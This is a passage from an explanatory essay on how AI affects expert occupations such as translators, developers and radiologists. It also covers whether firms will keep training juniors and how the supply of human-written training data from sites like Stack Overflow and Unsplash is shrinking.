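The figures could also be bad news for developers, who hope that cheaper software will lead people to want much more of it. If releases rise by 30 percent and downloads by less, demand may be less elastic than the industry assumes. In that case, once AI also learns to review and plan, companies would need fewer developers to make the software people want. Downloads are an imperfect measure of demand, because most companies write software for their own use that nobody downloads.

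The AI boom also creates work for developers directly. The bureau lists the development of AI software first among its reasons for expecting growth. Developers gave AI companies much of their best training material, and unlike translators or support staff, they are also the occupation those companies hire most. If investment in AI slowed, developers could lose jobs whether or not AI could replace them.

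### Radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret scans and write a report on each one. Developers train AI on scans paired with the findings in those reports, or with tumour outlines that radiologists draw for the purpose. Hospitals usually control both the scans and the reports, so radiologists have little say in who uses them.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or ten at most, AI would do better. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. The ten years are up, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reviews what happened:

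- The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent.
- Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year.
- In May 2026 there were 7,469 advertised vacancies, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days.
- Caseloads grew by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025.

If the last figure refers to all scans in the country, each radiologist now reads about 17 percent more scans than in 2018. If it refers to scans per radiologist, the national total has grown by about a third.

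CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that 1,041 of the 1,357 AI medical devices approved in the United States are for radiology. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience when Hinton spoke in 2016, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists. Gans considers the prediction within Hinton's expertise, but says the advice also depended on things Hinton knew less about. Hinton has since explained that he meant only the analysis of images.

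Several things kept radiologists in demand. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Nobody has settled who is responsible when an AI misses a tumour. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures. They had more scans to read because AI made scans quicker and cheaper to produce and the population was ageing. Training takes five or six years after medical school, so the number of radiologists couldn't grow quickly to meet rising demand, and their pay rose instead.

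Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, concludes that a complex job will survive until AI can do all of it, but the tasks left over may employ few people. He also cites accountants, who moved into advisory work when spreadsheets took over their calculations. But according to Autor and Thompson's figures, almost a third of bookkeeping jobs disappeared, and many of those workers can't have become advisers.

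Demand for radiologists depends more on how long the final reading takes than on whether the law requires it. Dr Jeff Chang, who founded a company that sells AI to radiologists, used to read 150 to 200 scans in a night shift. Over ten hours, that is three or four minutes each. His software drafts the conclusions of reports and saves close to an hour a shift, or about 10 percent. If better software let a radiologist approve a scan in one minute, she could meet Medicare's rule for three times as many scans, and hospitals would need fewer radiologists unless doctors ordered three times as many.

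Safety is a reason to keep the rule. Radiologists make errors on an estimated 3 to 5 percent of diagnostic images, and Knowable Magazine notes that an AI that is more reliable on average will still make some mistakes that people wouldn't. But a second reader helps only if she examines the image, and one minute may not be enough time to do that.

### What separates the cases

All five groups supplied a lot of training material, but radiologists are doing very well and freelance translators are doing badly, so how much an occupation supplied doesn't predict how it fared. Four other differences seem to matter more. The entries below are rough judgements.

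| Occupation | Share of the work AI can do | Extra demand when the work gets cheaper | Licence | How most are hired | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | Most | Large, but much of it goes to free tools | Mainly in courts | By the job or on staff | Fewer jobs, much lower freelance rates |
| Freelance writers | Most | Unclear | None | By the job | Fewer contracts, experience counts for less |
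| Support workers | Much of it | Little | Rare | On staff | Fewer jobs |
| Software developers | Much of it | Possibly large | None | On staff | Growth forecast, slow pay rises |
| Radiologists | Part of one main task | Large | Required | On staff or in a practice | More jobs, higher pay |

How buyers hire translators affects how soon a loss of work appears. An agency can send a freelancer fewer jobs or offer a lower rate the week it buys new software. A firm with salaried translators has to dismiss someone or wait for a resignation, and it can't easily cut a salary by 70 percent. This could be why the self-employed account for nearly all the recent fall in the number of American translators. If so, losses among salaried workers who do similar work will follow. But salaried staff may also do things that agencies never bought from freelancers, in which case they are safer and the freelance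 data are a poor guide to their prospects.

The effect also depends on which part of the job AI takes. The Financial Times contrasts developers, who have handed over the laborious typing and kept the problem-solving, with translators, who have lost the interesting part and now correct sentences they didn't write. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern among bookkeepers and inventory clerks. Translators fit it fairly well, since their rates have fallen and less skilled people have moved in. Developers fit it less well, because losing the routine part should have pushed their pay up, but last year it grew more slowly than the median for all workers.

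Licences also protect more work in some occupations than in others. A court interpreter has to be present for the whole hearing, while a radiologist only has to make the final reading.

Five chosen cases are too few to test four explanations, so they can't show which of these differences caused the outcomes. Radiologists differ from freelance writers in every column of the table, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the licence from the effects of growing demand or of tasks that AI can't do. People also write about radiologists because Hinton's prediction failed so visibly, and about translators because their trade is in trouble. Occupations where little changed attract fewer studies and are missing here.

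These cases also can't show how supplying training data affected demand for the experts, because they include no occupation that supplied little for comparison. Even if every American translator had refused to supply data, developers would still have had the bilingual documents that governments and international organisations publish.

A better test would compare people who do nearly the same work under different conditions, such as legal translators who need certification and marketing translators who don't, or salaried and freelance subtitlers in the same language. Official American statistics can't support the first comparison because they put all translators in one category with interpreters. Agencies have the records for the second, including what they paid per minute before and after they switched to post-editing.

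## Whether new experts will still be trained

Beginners become experts partly by doing the simple work that AI now does. If firms hire fewer beginners, the shortage of experts takes years to appear. In the city described earlier, where firms cut graduate hiring from 80 a year to 30, the number of lawyers with more than five years' experience stays the same for five years. After ten years it is 21 percent lower and still falling. The missing lawyers would also have written briefs and rubrics for later models to learn from.

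### How beginners pay for their training

A law firm that trains a graduate risks losing her to a rival that paid nothing for her training. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, firms train graduates anyway because they can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which recovers the cost of training before she leaves. If AI reviews the contracts, she has much less to offer the firm in return for training.

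Simple work seems most at risk. One senior engineer interviewed for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) learned his trade through menial programming tasks, and said his start-up had since given such tasks to AI with no measurable loss of productivity. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner when the tasks needed judgement and knowledge of context, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale.

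Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* (2025) models a trainee who can't pay for her training or promise to pay later, so she works for less than the value of what she produces. Her employer teaches her gradually, because she could leave once she knew everything. AI raises the skill level at which a trainee becomes useful, since she must do better than AI alone. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) calls this level the floor. AI can also raise the ceiling, by making fully trained people more productive.

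The result depends on the ratio of a fully trained graduate's output to the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the employer as it was before AI.

A simplified calculation shows where that number comes from. Suppose a fully trained lawyer's work is worth $200 an hour, and both she and the firm value money about 10 percent less for each year they have to wait for it. With ten years of training to go, the prospect of doing $200 work is worth about $74 an hour to her now. The firm can safely teach her enough at the start to produce $74 an hour, because she would gain nothing by leaving. With five years to go, it can bring her up to $121. Her output grows by about 10 percent a year, which offsets the discount, so in today's money each year of training is worth the same to the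 firm, $74 times the hours she works. If the training were longer, her output would have to start lower, and if it were shorter, the firm would get fewer years of it. Ten years is the best compromise, and the $74 she starts at is $200 divided by *e*.

If AI alone can do work worth more than $74 an hour, the firm has to start her at a higher level and gets fewer years of work from her. The table is based on 2,000 hours a year and leaves out her living costs.

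| | AI alone, per hour | Trained lawyer, per hour | Ratio | Length of training | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | – | $200 | – | 10 years | $1.47 million |
| AI does the simple work | $100 | $200 | 2 | 6.9 years | $1.39 million |
| AI does most of the work | $150 | $200 | 1.3 | 2.9 years | $0.86 million |
| AI also helps trained lawyers | $100 | $300 | 3 | 10 years | $2.21 million |

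The firm stops training lawyers when the gain no longer covers the cost of recruiting and supervising a trainee. It may continue even if the ratio is below 2.72. If AI alone did work worth $150 and trained lawyers did work worth $300, the ratio would be 2, but the firm would still gain $2.08 million.

Kellogg Insight describes some remedies. Trainees could agree to work for lower pay after their training, though in the model they can't credibly promise this. Governments could fund apprenticeships with grants or loans. Rayo prefers that universities teach students enough to be worth more than AI alone on their first day of work, which would move part of the cost from firms to students or taxpayers.

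### Learning from weaker mentors

Automation can slow the spread of expertise even if every beginner still finds a job. Ide (2025) shows how in a model where people are novices for one period and experts for the next. Each expert runs a project whose routine tasks go to novices or machines. A novice learns the expert's tacit knowledge by working beside her and becomes equally skilled. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) compares this model with its own.

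Suppose there are 1,000 experts and 1,000 novices, and each project needs two novices. The best 500 experts take all the novices, so the whole next generation learns from the better half. Machines then take over some of the routine work, and a project needs only 1.25 novices. Now 800 experts can run projects. Output jumps, because machines do the routine tasks better and because 300 more experts are at work. But these 300 are less skilled than the first 500, and 375 of the novices now learn from them.

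In Ide's numerical example, each project has 1.7 novices before the change and 1.2 after it, and machines are twice as productive as novices. The discount rate implies that a period is about ten years. The next table scales output to 100 when the machines arrive.

| Periods since the change | Output without the new machines | Output with them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 168 |
| 1 | 130 | 184 |
| 2 | 170 | 202 |
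| 3 | 222 | 221 |
| 4 | 289 | 242 |

People who are working when the machines are introduced gain, and those who start their careers three or four periods later lose. This happens because the best experts automate too readily. Novices would pay a great deal to learn from them, but can pay only with their labour, and wages can't fall below zero. The experts therefore can't charge for the full value of what they teach, so they give it too little weight when they choose between a novice and a machine.

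Growth falls only if the best experts train fewer novices in total. Machines that save a lot of supervision time could let each expert run more projects and train more people. That requires machines that are much better than novices, and projects that aren't held up by their slowest human task. Automating tasks that teach novices nothing doesn't slow growth, and creating new tasks for novices speeds it up. The numbers in the example are only illustrative. The basic model also leaves out what experts discover for themselves, so it probably overstates the loss in fields where people learn a lot on their own.

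Researchers have measured the fall in junior hiring but not where the juniors went. If leading firms cut their graduate intake and weaker firms hired the same people, total employment figures would not show the damage to their training.

In two other models, the outcome also depends on how productive the technology is. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, find that automating junior tasks lowers output in the long run if the technology is only just productive enough to adopt, because it makes careers that depend on experience less attractive, but raises output if the technology is sufficiently productive. In the model by Afrouzi and colleagues, beginners learn from the tasks that firms leave to them, while managers use the same AI to create new tasks. The same economy can settle into a state with a lot of learning or one with very little. Cheaper AI increases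 learning in the first state and can end it in the second. Profits are about the same in both, so firms have little reason to prefer the better one. Afrouzi and colleagues therefore propose taxing the profits from automation and subsidising the creation of new tasks, instead of taxing AI as a whole.

### AI that learns from people who use AI

Cai (2026), in *The AI Skill Trap*, connects the loss of skill with the loss of training data. In Cai's model, workers try to match a moving target, such as the best tax advice under rules that keep changing. A worker learns a lot about the target by doing the task herself, but if she delegates it to AI, she learns little and what she knows goes out of date. The AI learns from a record of what all the workers did.

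Suppose ten tax advisers each work out how a new rule applies. The average of ten independent judgements has about a third of the error of a single one. If nine of the advisers instead accept the AI's answer, the record still has ten entries, but only one adds new information. Each of the nine ignores this loss because her own entry hardly affects the AI she uses.

Workers then split into two groups. Those above a certain skill level benefit from doing much of the work themselves, and they become experts. Those below it are so much worse than AI that the gains from learning wouldn't make up for what they lose while learning before their careers end, so they stay dependent on AI. New graduates usually start below that level.

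Cai fitted the model to data on wage growth over people's careers and on early AI use. The next table compares the outcome when workers choose for themselves with the outcome a hypothetical planner would choose after taking the shared data into account. AI use runs from 0 to 1, and skill is in the model's own units.

| | All entrants start with little skill | Entrants' skill varies |
|---|---|---|
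| AI use, workers choose | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| AI use, planner chooses | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Average skill, workers choose | 16.8 | 20.3 |
| Average skill, planner chooses | 21.7 | 23.8 |
| Planner's improvement in data quality | 51% | 27% |
| Planner's long-run welfare gain | 11.8% | 7.2% |
| The same, counting the transition | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The last row weakens the case for intervention. People would have to accept worse results for years while they rebuilt their skills, which would offset most of the gain from intervening. The planner also leaves some workers dependent on AI, because the losses from teaching them would exceed the benefits.

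Better technology doesn't solve the problem in this model. When the AI processes data 20 times as efficiently, workers' AI use rises from 0.88 to 0.99, and the record contains even less new information.

The model leaves out companies like Mercor, through which AI developers can buy some of the judgements that ordinary work no longer produces. But the fees go to people who are already experts, and give employers no reason to train new ones.

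### What people stopped sharing

Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow, a public source of training data, had fallen by 25 percent relative to comparable sites. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had trouble getting access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then weak at mathematics. Posts by beginners and experts fell by similar amounts, and the votes that posts received hardly changed.

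*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found instead that newer users were the most likely to leave. Burtch and colleagues measured the age of the accounts that asked questions, whereas del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted each author's previous posts, including answers. Burtch and colleagues also found no decline in Reddit's programming communities, where people come partly to socialize.

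Yearly totals from PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) show how far the decline has gone since then.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,184,000 |
| 2022 | 1,336,000 |
| 2023 | 789,000 |
| 2024 | 399,000 |
| 2025 | 109,000 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,300 |

AI isn't the only cause of the decline in questions. Poleg notes in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the number was already falling before ChatGPT and that a moderators' strike disrupted the site in 2023. But the decline sped up after 2022, from 39 percent over the previous six years to 92 percent over the next three.

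At first, most of the lost questions were repetitive. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 percent after ChatGPT's release, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 percent, or about 1,670 a month. Developers gain more from a new question than from a repeated one, so this shift would have helped them, but by July 2026 the whole site received fewer questions in a month than that increase alone.

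Most of these programmers took their questions to a chatbot rather than withholding them, and the conversations now belong to the company that runs it. That company can learn from them if its terms allow, but its competitors and the public can't. The logs also lack the answers that experienced programmers used to write and others voted on.

Some photographers shared less work after their pictures were released for AI training. In 2020 the photo-sharing site Unsplash released 25,000 images for training commercial AI. Christian Peukert, Alexander Staub and their colleagues compared photographers whose pictures were in the release with others on the site, in a study summarised in Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release. Afterwards the affected photographers uploaded about 40 percent fewer new images and were more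 likely to leave, and the gap widened after August 2022, when image generators became widely available. Professionals reacted more strongly than casual users. The affected photographers were also three times as likely to join a paid tier that excludes AI training.

Nobody asked them why, but their Instagram activity didn't change, which suggests they objected to Unsplash in particular. The variety of new images on the site fell by only about 4 percent over three years. Enough other people kept uploading to fill most of the gap, much as Ben's records could largely replace Ana's.

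### Synthetic data and automatic checking

Developers can replace some missing human data with synthetic data, which is written by a model. If a model trains repeatedly on its own output, each generation gets worse, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compare to photocopying a photocopy. The risk is much smaller if something outside the model can reject bad examples.

Cai argues that reinforcement learning can replace fresh human data where a system gets frequent, reliable feedback on whether its attempts succeeded. Games with fixed rules, formal mathematics and protein structure prediction meet these conditions. A program that plays against itself gets a result after every game, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each proof. In these fields AI has gone beyond the human examples it started from. Code nearly meets these conditions, but tests don't show whether anyone wanted the program.

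Most professional work gives no such signal. Models now do much of the grading of this work, but experts still have to write and update the rubrics. AI developers' spending on commissioned data was still rising steeply in the first half of 2026, which suggests that synthetic data had not replaced it.

Developers may still need experts for some tasks in a profession but not for others. A bank learns whether a borrower repaid no matter who approved the loan, so its records stay useful for training even if AI makes every decision. But nobody records whether a manager's reorganisation was better than the one she rejected. When there is no such record, developers need experts' judgement, and so they need people who still have it.

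### Scarce experts or unnecessary ones

A shortage of successors could raise the pay of today's experts. Suppose AI takes over beginners' work in the city but doesn't save experienced lawyers any time, and the price elasticity of demand for their work is 0.5. If there were 21 percent fewer experienced lawyers after ten years, their pay would have to rise by about 60 percent to reduce demand by the same proportion. Something similar has already happened to radiologists.

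If AI also halves the hours that experienced lawyers spend on each case and clients get the full saving, firms want 29 percent fewer of them at the old rate. That drop in demand is larger than the shortfall in experienced lawyers, so their pay falls by about 19 percent. Their pay falls whenever AI saves more than 38 percent of those hours, even though there are fewer of them. With smaller savings, the shortage raises their pay.

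Higher pay also requires that clients can't get the work from lawyers elsewhere or from less experienced lawyers who use AI. Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, expects AI to multiply the value of small advantages in judgement, which would favour the very best experts. Checking AI's work could become a large part of what experts sell. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that checking will cost more as fewer juniors gain deep experience. But more clients will probably go without checks as the price rises. Some companies already publish machine translations that nobody has read.

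For AI to make senior experts unnecessary, developers must first capture their judgement in recordings and rubrics while enough of them are still practising. The models must then be kept up to date with new laws and treatments, using either automatic checks or automatically recorded outcomes. Clients and regulators must also accept work that no expert has approved. Software meets these conditions more fully than law or medicine does, so experienced programmers are more likely than experienced doctors to become unnecessary.

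Whether today's experts benefit from a shortage also depends on how soon AI replaces them. The city's shortage of experienced lawyers doesn't begin for five years. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI could beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, such AI would arrive before the shortage, and experts would never benefit from it. But if organisations change as slowly as Kapoor and his co-authors expect, many of today's experts could be in short supply for the rest of their careers.

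AI could also become good enough to end most junior hiring but not good enough to replace senior staff. Clients would pay more for a shrinking group of experts, and fewer experts would be available to train the AI. High pay would eventually give firms a reason to train beginners again, but graduates hired then would need years of practice and would have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from.
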